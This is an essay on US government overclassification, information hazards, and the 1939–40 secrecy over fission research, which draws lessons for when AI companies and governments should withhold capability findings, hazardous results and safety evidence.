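# Lessons from Overclassification for Managing AI Information Hazards

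## What overclassification and information hazards are

Overclassification means keeping information secret when it does not meet the legal standard for secrecy, or when secrecy does more harm than disclosure would. An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The idea of overclassification grew out of complaints about government secrecy, especially in the United States, while the idea of information hazards comes from philosophy. Both apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments hold results that could help an attacker but that a defender, a regulator or another researcher may need just as much.

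### How the United States classifies information

Classification is a government's formal decision to restrict information to people with official permission to see it. In the United States, the president sets more of the rules than Congress does. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes a system that runs almost entirely on executive orders. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which Congress placed under a separate statute.

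*Executive Order 13526*, issued by President Barack Obama in 2009, sets out the current classification rules. A new president may replace such an order but need not, and the first President Bush never did (Federation of American Scientists, *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information*, 2016). In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that supervises the system, still named Executive Order 13526 as the source of the rules (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). The White House had announced no replacement by early December.

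Under the order an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", the power to make a first decision that something is secret.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence methods, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
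- The official can reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, so it normally excludes a training method that a private company develops with its own money, however dangerous the method may be. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

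Information is classified by how much its disclosure could be expected to damage national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one, and an official with significant doubt about whether to classify information at all should leave it unclassified. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the meaning of "damage," which nobody has defined precisely. Harper wants Congress to set up a task force to define "damage to the national security" strictly, because agencies looking at the same document can currently reach opposite conclusions.

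Few people hold original classification authority. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and anyone to whom they delegate it in writing. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

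Most classification is derivative, which means marking a new document secret because it draws on material already classified. An analyst who summarises a Secret cable in a new memo, for example, has to mark the memo Secret too, and needs no special authority to do so. If the memo draws on several sources, it takes the longest period of secrecy among them. Analysts also work from classification guides, which list an agency's original decisions and tell staff how to apply them. According to figures Harper cites, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The oversight office has published no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

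A mistake in one classification guide can spread into thousands of documents because their writers follow its instructions. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office checked nine guides from three organisations and found eight deficient in some respect. Three of the eight failed to give specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. The sample is small, and some of the faults were clerical, such as a missing signature. A missing reason is more serious, because later readers cannot tell whether the original reason still holds.

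To see a classified document, a person needs both a security clearance and a need to know. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. Need to know is the rule that even a cleared person sees only the secrets their task requires. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read classified documents about satellites. This rule limits what any one spy can steal, but it can also keep a document from the cleared person best placed to notice an error in it.

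### How secrecy ends

An official who classifies something should set a date or event that will end the classification. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless the agency head exempts them on one of nine grounds, such as that their release would reveal a human source or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Most exempted records then face further deadlines at 50 and 75 years, with narrower exceptions. Obama also ruled out indefinite classification.

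Some routes to declassification are quicker. For intelligence, Congress makes the final decision in some procedures and the president does in others (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Any US person can also request a review, which the agency that produced the information decides. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of experts and senior officials whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. Officials with lawful access to a secret can also challenge its classification, and agencies may not punish them for it.

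The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, and the Information Security Oversight Office traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines for answering. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gives an example of what is waiting. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks compiled a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that the president had received about al-Qaeda beforehand. More than two decades later, the summary was still classified, against the commission's stated wishes.

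Under the order, information also stays classified after an unauthorised person publishes it, so officials may have to keep guarding what is already public.

Declassification has its own dangers. In July 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a former official who warned that the acting intelligence chief could expose hacking tools and get people killed if he declassified material carelessly.

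### Two senses of overclassification

In the simpler sense, overclassification means breaking the rules by classifying information that does not meet the standard. An example is a memo marked Secret because it would embarrass the agency. Obama barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. He also barred them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

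Classifying information can also do more harm than good even when the information fully meets the standard. Suppose an agency knows of a weakness in software that hospitals use. Disclosing it could help an enemy, so the agency may lawfully classify it. But if criminals also find the weakness, they can attack hospitals that could have fixed it had they known.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. Better training, inspection and appeals can catch information that fails the standard. They do little about information that meets it, since the standard considers only the damage from disclosure and not the harm from secrecy. The order does allow the two to be weighed in "some exceptional cases", where the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the need for protection and the information should then be released. But the head or a senior official of the agency concerned has discretion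 over that decision, and the provision gives nobody a right to contest it in court. An agency that feels the damage from disclosure directly, and the harm from secrecy hardly at all, will probably decide that few cases are exceptional.

Overclassification also harms national security itself. At a panel in November 2025, members of the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea with the people who need it.

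### What an information hazard is

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information could cause harm directly or help someone cause it. A false rumour does not count, however much damage it does, while true information can count even if no harm has occurred. Information that meets the definition may also do good, as would be the case for most of what engineers know about explosives, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it.

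Bostrom divided the hazards further, and *Types of information hazards*, a glossary on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his definitions. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can also be hazardous, even without details, if people learn from it that something is possible or worth trying. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. This makes restricting a publication difficult, because a visible attempt to suppress it attracts attention to it.

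Classified information and hazardous information overlap only in part. An embarrassing memo can be classified even if it poses no hazard. Officials cannot classify a biologist's unpublished result, however hazardous, if the government neither owns nor controls it. The same is true of much AI research, and the company that did the work decides first whether to publish or withhold it.

### Three kinds of AI information

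"AI research" is too broad a category for deciding what to withhold. It includes methods that make models more capable, findings that help someone do harm, and evidence about how safe a model is. These have different uses, and different people gain and lose when a company or government withholds them.

An algorithmic insight is a method or know-how that significantly improves AI systems or lowers the cost of training them. A company that keeps one secret gains a lead over its competitors, and its government may gain one over rival states. The US government has endorsed seeking such a national advantage. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a directive for agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. The public also benefits if secrecy keeps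 a powerful method from someone reckless. University researchers and smaller companies lose out, as do outside safety researchers, who cannot study the risks of a method they have never seen. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is being cautious or protecting its commercial interests, since both motives lead it to publish less.

Some findings can help people do harm, such as a working attack on common software or laboratory steps for making a dangerous virus. Withholding these findings gives potential victims time to protect themselves, if attackers don't already have them. But it also hurts defenders who are denied access. Anthropic, a US AI company, restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model is skilled at hacking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported in mid-June that the US government's own cyberdefence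 agency had received full access only about a week earlier and still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

Software engineers have long partly addressed this problem through coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw first to those who can fix it and later to the public, usually by a set date. An executive order of June 2026 applies a similar approach to whole AI models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

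Evidence about a model's safety includes test results, known failures and records of accidents. The developer usually benefits most from keeping this evidence private, because it avoids bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. There are also legitimate reasons for secrecy. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and make the test unreliable, and a detailed account of how a safeguard fails can help people defeat it. But when the evidence stays private, users cannot judge what they are relying on, regulators cannot tell whether a rule is needed, and other developers may repeat the same mistake. Obama's order prohibits government officials from classifying a report to hide an error, but it does not cover a company that withholds its own report.

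One document can contain more than one kind of information. The public may learn from a capability finding (a result that shows what a model can do) that a model can help plan an attack, but attackers may also learn from it which model to use. It is often possible to publish the conclusion of such a document and withhold the method. Similarly, when secrets make up only a small part of a document, the order directs classifying officials to move them into a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate.

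### Weighing a restriction

Cases as different as a bomb design and a virus paper can be compared by asking the same questions of each: what was restricted, from whom, for how long, who could check the decision, and what happened. The last question is the hardest to answer fairly. When secrecy fails, scandals and inquiries leave a record, but an attack that secrecy prevented is hard to observe, and the secret itself may still be protected.

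A simple model helps to show why duration matters so much. It is an illustration, and its numbers measure nothing real. Suppose that secrecy prevents an amount of harm *h* each month until the information leaks or someone else finds the same result without access to the secret, which is independent rediscovery. Call the number of months until then *T*. Suppose also that secrecy costs *c* each month in slower defence, uncorrected errors and lost oversight, for the *M* months that the restriction lasts. Then:

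Net value = (*T* × *h*) − (*M* × *c*)

The formula assumes that the restriction lasts at least until rediscovery or a leak. If it ends sooner, it prevents harm only for as long as it lasts, and *M* takes the place of *T*. With *h* at 10 and *c* at 3, the results are:

| Months until rediscovery or leak (*T*) | Months of restriction (*M*) | Harm prevented | Cost of secrecy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
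| 6 | 24 | 60 | 72 | −12 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | 18 | +42 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 18 | −8 |

Although secrecy prevents more than three times as much harm per month as it causes, a two-year restriction does more harm than good if others rediscover the information after six months. Lifting the restriction at six months makes it well worthwhile. But if rediscovery takes only one month, even a six-month restriction does more harm than good.

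The rules for classified information make it easy for *M* to exceed *T*. Classification lasts ten years by default, leaked information officially stays classified, and appeals wait in a long queue. Often nobody knows that *T* has passed, because a foreign laboratory that makes the same discovery has no reason to announce it.

The model's largest omission is irreversible harm. A government can later publish information it withheld, but it cannot recall a pathogen's recipe once released, so a small chance of catastrophe may justify a restriction even when the averages favor disclosure. Secrecy can also cause irreversible harm, for example if patients die of an error that outside doctors would have caught. The model also holds *h* and *c* constant, but *h* should fall as defenders repair their systems, and *c* may rise as more people come to depend on something faulty. Finally, the model treats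 secrecy as all or nothing. Telling only the people who can fix a flaw may reduce *c* sharply while barely changing *h*, though each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely and *T* shorter.

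## Why American officials classify too much

American officials classify too much mainly because their agencies may punish them for revealing a secret but almost never for creating an unnecessary one. A Defense Department committee said so in 1956, and later reviews have repeated it. Presidents and Congress have since adopted some of the remedies these reviews proposed, including expiry dates and an appeals panel, but they have done little to change what officials are punished for.

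### Half a century of reviews

The fullest official account is the Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997). Congress created the commission, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired it. An appendix to the report, *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, is a good short guide to earlier inquiries.

A 1956 committee led by Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, looked for ways to stop leaks. After three months it judged the classification system "sound in concept" but found that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". It blamed vague standards and the failure to punish people who classified too much.

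A year later the Wright Commission, which Congress had set up to examine government security, warned that overclassification itself endangered the nation. It wanted to abolish the Confidential level and let only agency heads make original classification decisions. It also favored strict protection of secrets, and wanted to make it a crime for anyone, including journalists, to disclose classified information.

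The Moss Subcommittee of the House of Representatives studied overclassification for two years before its first report in 1958. One paper it questioned was a Navy study of shark attacks, still classified more than a decade after the Second World War. The study even included a 1916 article from a Brooklyn museum's magazine, according to *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023), a Brennan Center for Justice lawyer's testimony to a Senate committee. The subcommittee wanted a review or release date on every classified document, an independent body to hear complaints, and discipline for officials who overclassified.

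Three Pentagon-backed reviews followed. In 1970 a task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that the Defense Department could drop perhaps 90 percent of its classification of scientific and technical information. It thought such secrecy could easily do more harm than good by stifling criticism. The Stilwell Commission found in 1985 that decisions to classify received "little scrutiny", though it blamed poor application of the rules more than the rules themselves. The Joint Security Commission, which also reported to the head of the CIA, said in 1994 that the system had "grown out of control".

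In 1997 the Moynihan Commission described a system that "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". In 2004 the 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and excessive division of information between agencies.

Goitein says that governments "almost never adopted" what the reviews recommended. That is fair for the years just after each report, but several ideas did arrive decades later:

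| Review | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coolidge, 1956 | Let fewer officials classify at Top Secret | Original classifiers at all levels fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to 1,661 in 2024 |
| Wright, 1957 | Abolish the Confidential level | The level still exists |
| Moss, 1958 | Date every classified document for review or release | The rules now require a date, but release often comes much later |
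| Moss, 1958 | Set up independent review of complaints | An appeals panel began deciding cases in 1996 |
| Moss, 1958 | Discipline officials who overclassify | The rules provide for penalties, which agencies hardly use |
| Seitz, 1970 | Limit most scientific and technical secrets to five years | The default for all subjects is ten years |
| Moynihan, 1997 | Put the system's principles into a statute | Executive orders still govern most of it |
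| 9/11, 2004 | Give officials incentives to share | Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 |

The first draft of the 1995 executive order on classification left out the Confidential level. According to *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, the level was kept because the armed forces would have had to buy stronger safes if Confidential papers became Secret, and because officials feared that the change might disrupt espionage prosecutions.

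Presidents and agencies took cutting the number of original classifiers further than any other reform, but it did little to reduce the amount of classification. Original classifiers accounted for only 6 percent of classification actions in the early 1990s. The other 94 percent were derivative actions, which about three million government and industry employees could take.

### How much is overclassified

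Estimates of the share of classified information that does not need protection run from about 1 percent to about 90 percent. The low figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). In 1992 it reviewed nearly 11,000 classified documents and concluded that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and that another 1.7 percent were questionable. In 1996 its director estimated that the share was 5 to 10 percent "at most". Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council, thought that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. A senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2004 that about half of classification was unnecessary.

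The oversight office at least read a large sample of documents, but its reviewers presumably judged each one by the existing standard, which is easy to meet if any plausible damage is enough. McDaniel and the Pentagon official drew on valuable experience, but neither estimate seems to rest on a sample others could check. House staff also arrived at roughly nine-tenths in a 1985 study, but they measured documents against a stricter system they were proposing. So part of the gap exists because people define overclassification differently. The Moynihan Commission doubted that anyone could determine the number precisely, or that doing so would help much.

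The newest inspection figures don't show how much information is overclassified either. The Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent, most often a missing list of sources. Some documents were marked to stay classified for the wrong length of time, which may mean years of needless secrecy, but a document with faulty paperwork can still contain a real secret.

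Yearly counts of classification decisions don't measure how many were mistaken. The National Coalition for History reported 53,425 original and 52.8 million derivative decisions for fiscal year 2015, and the last published count, for 2017, was similar. A single decision may cover a one-page memo or a document of several hundred pages. Agencies also count inconsistently. One agency that the oversight office inspected in 2024 had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

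The data on costs are worse. The Moynihan Commission put 1995 spending on protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion, excluding the CIA's costs. Industry spent about half of that. No recent total is as useful. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations alone in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The oversight office could not tell whether spending had swung that widely or agencies had changed their accounting. Even a good total would leave out the harm to people who needed the information and never saw it.

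Appeals offer a different kind of evidence, because the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), drawn from several agencies, reviews documents that one agency has refused to release. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* reports that, in an early tally of 1,195 documents, the panel released 24 percent in full and another 40 percent in part. By the end of fiscal year 2015, it had ruled on more than 2,400 documents and released more of the text in over 1,800, or about three-quarters, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). In fiscal year 2024, it ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency's decision on 7.

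An overturn rate near 80 percent shows that agencies often go on defending secrets that officials from other agencies, with no stake in the original decision, consider safe to release. It doesn't mean that 80 percent of all secrets are unnecessary, because appellants choose which documents to fight over. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers dominates the process. These researchers pick old records, which may have needed protection when they were classified. One of the 2024 cases, for example, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and an official who classified those papers at the time may have been right.

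### Why an official reaches for the stamp

The rules for original classification give officials wide discretion. The permitted categories are broad. For example, one covers the foreign relations and activities of the United States. An official must be able to describe the damage from disclosure but, as Goitein points out, does not have to write it down, and normally nobody checks. The Moynihan Commission found that officials often classified whatever fell into a category without considering damage at all.

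Classifying is also quicker, because an official must check a document for sensitive material before leaving it unclassified but can mark it secret in seconds. Former staff of the defense secretary's office admitted classifying nearly everything they wrote before a decision was final.

Penalties also encourage overclassification. The Coolidge Committee observed that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing something sensitive but rarely for protecting too much. Executive orders have since allowed penalties for overclassification. President Nixon's order allowed reprimands for repeated abuse, President Carter's added suspension and dismissal, and President Obama's covers even negligent overclassification. But agencies have no regular way to discover who overclassifies, and Goitein told the Senate that no one had ever faced serious consequences for it.

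Classification gives some officials advantages beyond safety. A secret document is more likely to reach the top of a busy superior's pile. Officials can also use classification to keep critics out of a project or rival agencies out of a subject. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had reclassified some material at a higher level to keep it from National Counterterrorism Center staff. Classification can also hide misconduct. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephone to find material that would discredit him, and information about the wiretap was Top Secret.

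Officials usually overclassify without any bad motive. Suppose an analyst writes a warning about smuggling through a port, and one sentence draws on a Secret report and would point to an informant. She can mark the whole warning Secret and send it immediately, or she can spend two hours removing the sentence and checking the rest so that she can send an unclassified version to forty port inspectors who have no clearances.

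An example with invented numbers, measured in working days, shows how her interests differ from everyone else's. Suppose she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a clue and exposing the informant. That would do harm equivalent to 5,000 days, and she would lose the equivalent of 500 days from her career. Suppose also that each inspector wastes half a day without the warning.

| | Mark it all Secret | Remove the sentence |
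|---|---|---|
| Cost to the analyst | 0 | 0.25 for checking + 0.5 in expected punishment = 0.75 |
| Cost to everyone else | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5 |

By marking everything Secret, she saves herself three-quarters of a day but leaves other people 15 days worse off than the alternative would. This assumes that exposing the informant would do harm equivalent to 5,000 lost days. At 20,000 days, the two choices would be equally bad for others, and above that she would be right to be cautious. But she would mark the warning Secret in either case, because she doesn't count the inspectors' lost time.

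A penalty for overclassifying would change her mind only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeded 0.75 days. If someone checked one document in ten, a penalty of eight days would be enough. But the oversight office checked only 161 documents in 2024, and officials made 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, which suggests odds closer to one in 300,000. At those odds, the penalty would have to be about 900 years' work. Agencies also inspect themselves, with the equivalent of 649 full-time staff, so the true odds are higher. Still, penalties can only be so harsh, and for most officials they would matter only if checks were much more frequent.

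Once the analyst has marked her warning Secret, anyone who quotes it is supposed to carry the marking forward, even on sentences that never needed it. In principle derivative classifiers exercise no judgment, but the guides they follow can be so vague that they have to. Goitein quotes a State Department guide that told staff to classify information whose release might "inflame emotions" or otherwise harm American interests in an international dispute. At one agency inspected in 2024, none of the employees interviewed even knew that its guide existed.

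The Moynihan Commission found a memo about a "family day", when relatives could visit an intelligence agency. The memo was classified Confidential because the person who signed it worked under cover. That person's identity did need protecting, but leaving out the name would have protected it without classifying the memo.

An AI company that fires people for leaking, but never asks how its secrecy has harmed outsiders, gives its employees much the same reasons to withhold a safety result as government officials have to classify too much.

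### Labels for information that is not classified

Officials can restrict a document without classifying it. Agencies have long used labels such as "For Official Use Only" for information they consider sensitive but that does not qualify as a national security secret. Some labels protect information that plainly deserves it, such as medical records. But the Moynihan Commission found that virtually any employee could apply one of these labels with little oversight, whereas only designated officials can make an original classification decision.

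A House subcommittee counted 62 labels for restricting unclassified information in 1971. The commission found at least 52 in the 1990s, with different rules at different agencies. Staff sometimes mistook the labels for a fourth level of classification and locked the documents away. The confusion also led to more actual classification, because some officials admitted improperly classifying information when they did not trust other agencies to protect it under a weaker label.

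In 2010 Obama ordered agencies to replace their own labels with a single system, called Controlled Unclassified Information. Each label must be based on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so an employee's sense that something is sensitive is no longer enough. Agencies were supposed to adopt policies by the end of 2020. By the end of fiscal year 2024 only half had done so, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to finish until December 2029. The pandemic delayed the work. Many agencies also slowed down after a White House review began in 2022, because they were waiting for new rules, which were never issued.

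### What defenders did not know before September 11

The usual argument against overclassification is that the public has a right to know. The September 11 attacks gave officials their own reason to worry about it, because secrecy had kept information from the people trying to prevent an attack.

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. The CIA had tracked al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and learned that he held a US visa. By March 2000 it knew that his companion al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put the two men on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. When the FBI then began looking for al-Mihdhar, an analyst at its headquarters told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search because the lead came from intelligence.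 The 9/11 Commission concluded that the people involved had misunderstood the rules on sharing information.

Overclassification in the narrow sense explains little of the failure to share intelligence before the September 11 attacks. The CIA was right to classify its surveillance, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. The need-to-know rule requires someone to judge in advance who will need a piece of information. Goitein argues that this was easier in the Cold War, when the government knew its adversary and which officials were working against it. When the adversary is a small group with unknown targets, the person who needs the information may be someone its holder has never heard of. Legal barriers between criminal and intelligence work and simple failures to pass messages on made the problem worse. Nobody can be sure that better sharing would have stopped the attacks,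 but it would have given the FBI more than a year to look for two of the hijackers instead of a few weeks.

The government can give more people access to information without publishing it. Until the mid-1990s, many satellite images went only to people with access to a special compartment above the normal classification levels. From 1995, the government issued about 95 percent of the images from one class of satellite systems at the Secret level. Military users, few of whom held higher clearances, could then see them, but the public still could not.

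### The case for caution

Not everyone accepts that the government classifies far too much. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the department's classification system in 1995, called it "fundamentally sound", and denied that needless classification explained how much secret material it held. The oversight office's low estimates of needless classification support him, if the legal standard is the right test.

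Secrecy has also had successes. The Moynihan Commission cites the protection of Allied codebreaking in the Second World War, the development of spy planes at Lockheed's Skunk Works, and the secret diplomacy before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. It also cites a failure of secrecy that led to deaths, when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed the agency's sources to Moscow. Most of secrecy's recent wartime successes are still classified.

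The hardest argument to answer is that harmless fragments can reveal a secret when combined. A fuel order, a list of cancelled leave and a request for desert maps might each be trivial, but together they could show where and when a military unit will deploy. An official who judges each paper alone would release all three. Adversaries are more likely to piece the secret together if they have large databases or AI that can read thousands of documents at once.

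The argument is sound but has no natural limit, since almost any fact could be part of some pattern. Government officials faced this problem in 1986, when they proposed a new category of restricted information to prevent adversaries from assembling technical secrets out of unclassified sources. They quickly dropped the plan after people objected that the government was trying to control commercial databases. Obama's order is narrower, letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. This protects the compilation without making every item secret, but it doesn't stop an adversary from collecting the items independently. An official who wants to withhold an item should at least be able to name the secret it would help reveal and explain why an adversary could not get the same item elsewhere.

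### What the reforms changed

Expiry dates have worked less well in practice than on paper. In fiscal year 2011, officials chose ten years or less for 70 percent of their original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But in several other years they chose 25 years more often than ten or less. Documents also do not usually become public when their dates arrive. Goitein says agencies rarely review records before the 25-year mark unless someone requests them. Even then, each agency with an interest in a document wants to read it first, although under the order documents should be declassified with or without a review.

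The deadlines have at least forced agencies to review their old records. In 2015 they reviewed 87 million pages under the main declassification programs and released 37 million. Since 2022 the State Department has used AI to help review old diplomatic cables, and it had processed 450,000 of them by June 2024. Faster review may shrink the backlog, but it doesn't help people who needed the information decades earlier, when it was new.

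Requiring written reasons has been a weaker reform. From 1995 an original classifier had to state why information was classified, but could satisfy the rule by citing one of the permitted categories. The CIA and the Department of Energy asked their classifiers for a fuller explanation and told the Moynihan Commission that this was no great burden, which suggests that the rest of the government could have done the same. The National Security Council took a simpler approach, with an email system that would not send or print an internal message until the author had certified whether it needed classification. One former official said this helped reduce classification there. That is thin evidence, but the approach fits the incentives officials face, because it makes the author stop and choose.

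Congress's main attempt was the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. It required regular training for people who classify, told inspectors general to evaluate their agencies twice by 2016, and let agencies consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses. It did not make officials more likely to face consequences for overclassifying. In 2015, derivative decisions fell by 32 percent and original decisions rose by 14 percent, but the counts don't show whether the Act caused either change. Its training requirements have had uneven results. Of the five agencies whose training the Information Security Oversight Office inspected in 2024, only one was actively cutting off access for staff who had missed it. Another agency's course for derivative classifiers left out some of the rules on what officials may not classify.

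The appeals panel has the best record of the reforms, judging only by the cases it decides. It rules by majority, so an agency that wants to keep a secret cannot veto its release. But the panel handles very few cases. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others without a ruling and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 pending. At that pace, it would need about fifty years to clear the queue. Its rulings have also had little influence on some agencies, which have kept withholding the same kinds of information.

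ISOO (2026) issued new procedures in August 2026 that are meant to fix both problems. The panel can send a case back to an agency that never answered and set a new deadline of a year for a first decision or 180 days for an internal appeal. Its rulings now set precedents, and agencies must revise their classification guides to match. The procedures are too new to have produced results, and an agency that ignored the first deadline may ignore the second. But if agencies comply, a single ruling could correct a guide and therefore the markings on every later document that staff classify with it.

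## Nuclear information made secret by law from its creation

Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should. Since 1946, American law has instead treated information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, under a doctrine known as "born secret". The first people to keep nuclear secrets were physicists, who began in 1939 and 1940 without an order from any government.

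### The physicists' silence of 1939 and 1940

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and that Germany might use it in a bomb. Early in 1939 he began asking colleagues not to publish. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real. Fermi eventually agreed to go along with the majority.

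Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington working on the same problem promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but joined it.

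Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had reported in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons, refused to stop publishing. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, feared losing credit and funding to competitors, and doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany. A mistaken news release had also led his team to think that Americans had already announced the result. In April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

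Because of that paper, a British physicist warned his government, German scientists wrote to two ministries, and official research began in both countries. Silence in 1939 might therefore have delayed the German project, but probably not for long. By early 1940, according to Weart, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find the right materials.

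A second attempt succeeded. Scientists in the warring countries stopped publishing on fission in September 1939, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations. That spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. In June the *Physical Review* published a Berkeley paper reporting the first step of the process Turner had predicted, and British scientists protested.

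Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then arranged for journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before publication. The committee let harmless papers through, showed sensitive ones to a few researchers, and promised to publish those later with their original dates. The government had no part in this review. One of its committees had heard the idea from a visiting admiral in April but had not acted on it. When researchers in California discovered plutonium that December, the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

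### Did the silence hinder Germany?

The best-known of the withheld results concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite was far easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept it secret.

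In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, got a much higher figure and concluded that graphite would not work. Germany turned to heavy water instead but never had enough. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the rules, also suggests that the German effort might have gone very differently. *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares the wartime reactor projects, says Bothe's experiment had profound consequences for Germany.

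*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) compares the German and American reports and undercuts this story. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and lower is better for a moderator. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg predicted 3.0 for carbon, the figure Fermi later measured. Another German physicist calculated that anything up to 7.8 might still work. Bothe's figure was 7.5, give or take 1. The modern value is about 3.15.

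Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and partly because he used an inaccurate prewar value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The Americans used the same value. Fermi's graphite was impure too, and Park and colleagues think he came close to the right answer only because of errors in his method. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

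German scientists also found the impurity without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, and the German army knew about it when it reviewed the uranium project in February 1942. The army still ruled out graphite because it believed German industry could not make a purer kind. Coke, the raw material, was also very scarce, and the steel industry needed it. The Americans had also considered other moderators until they found an unusually pure source of coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

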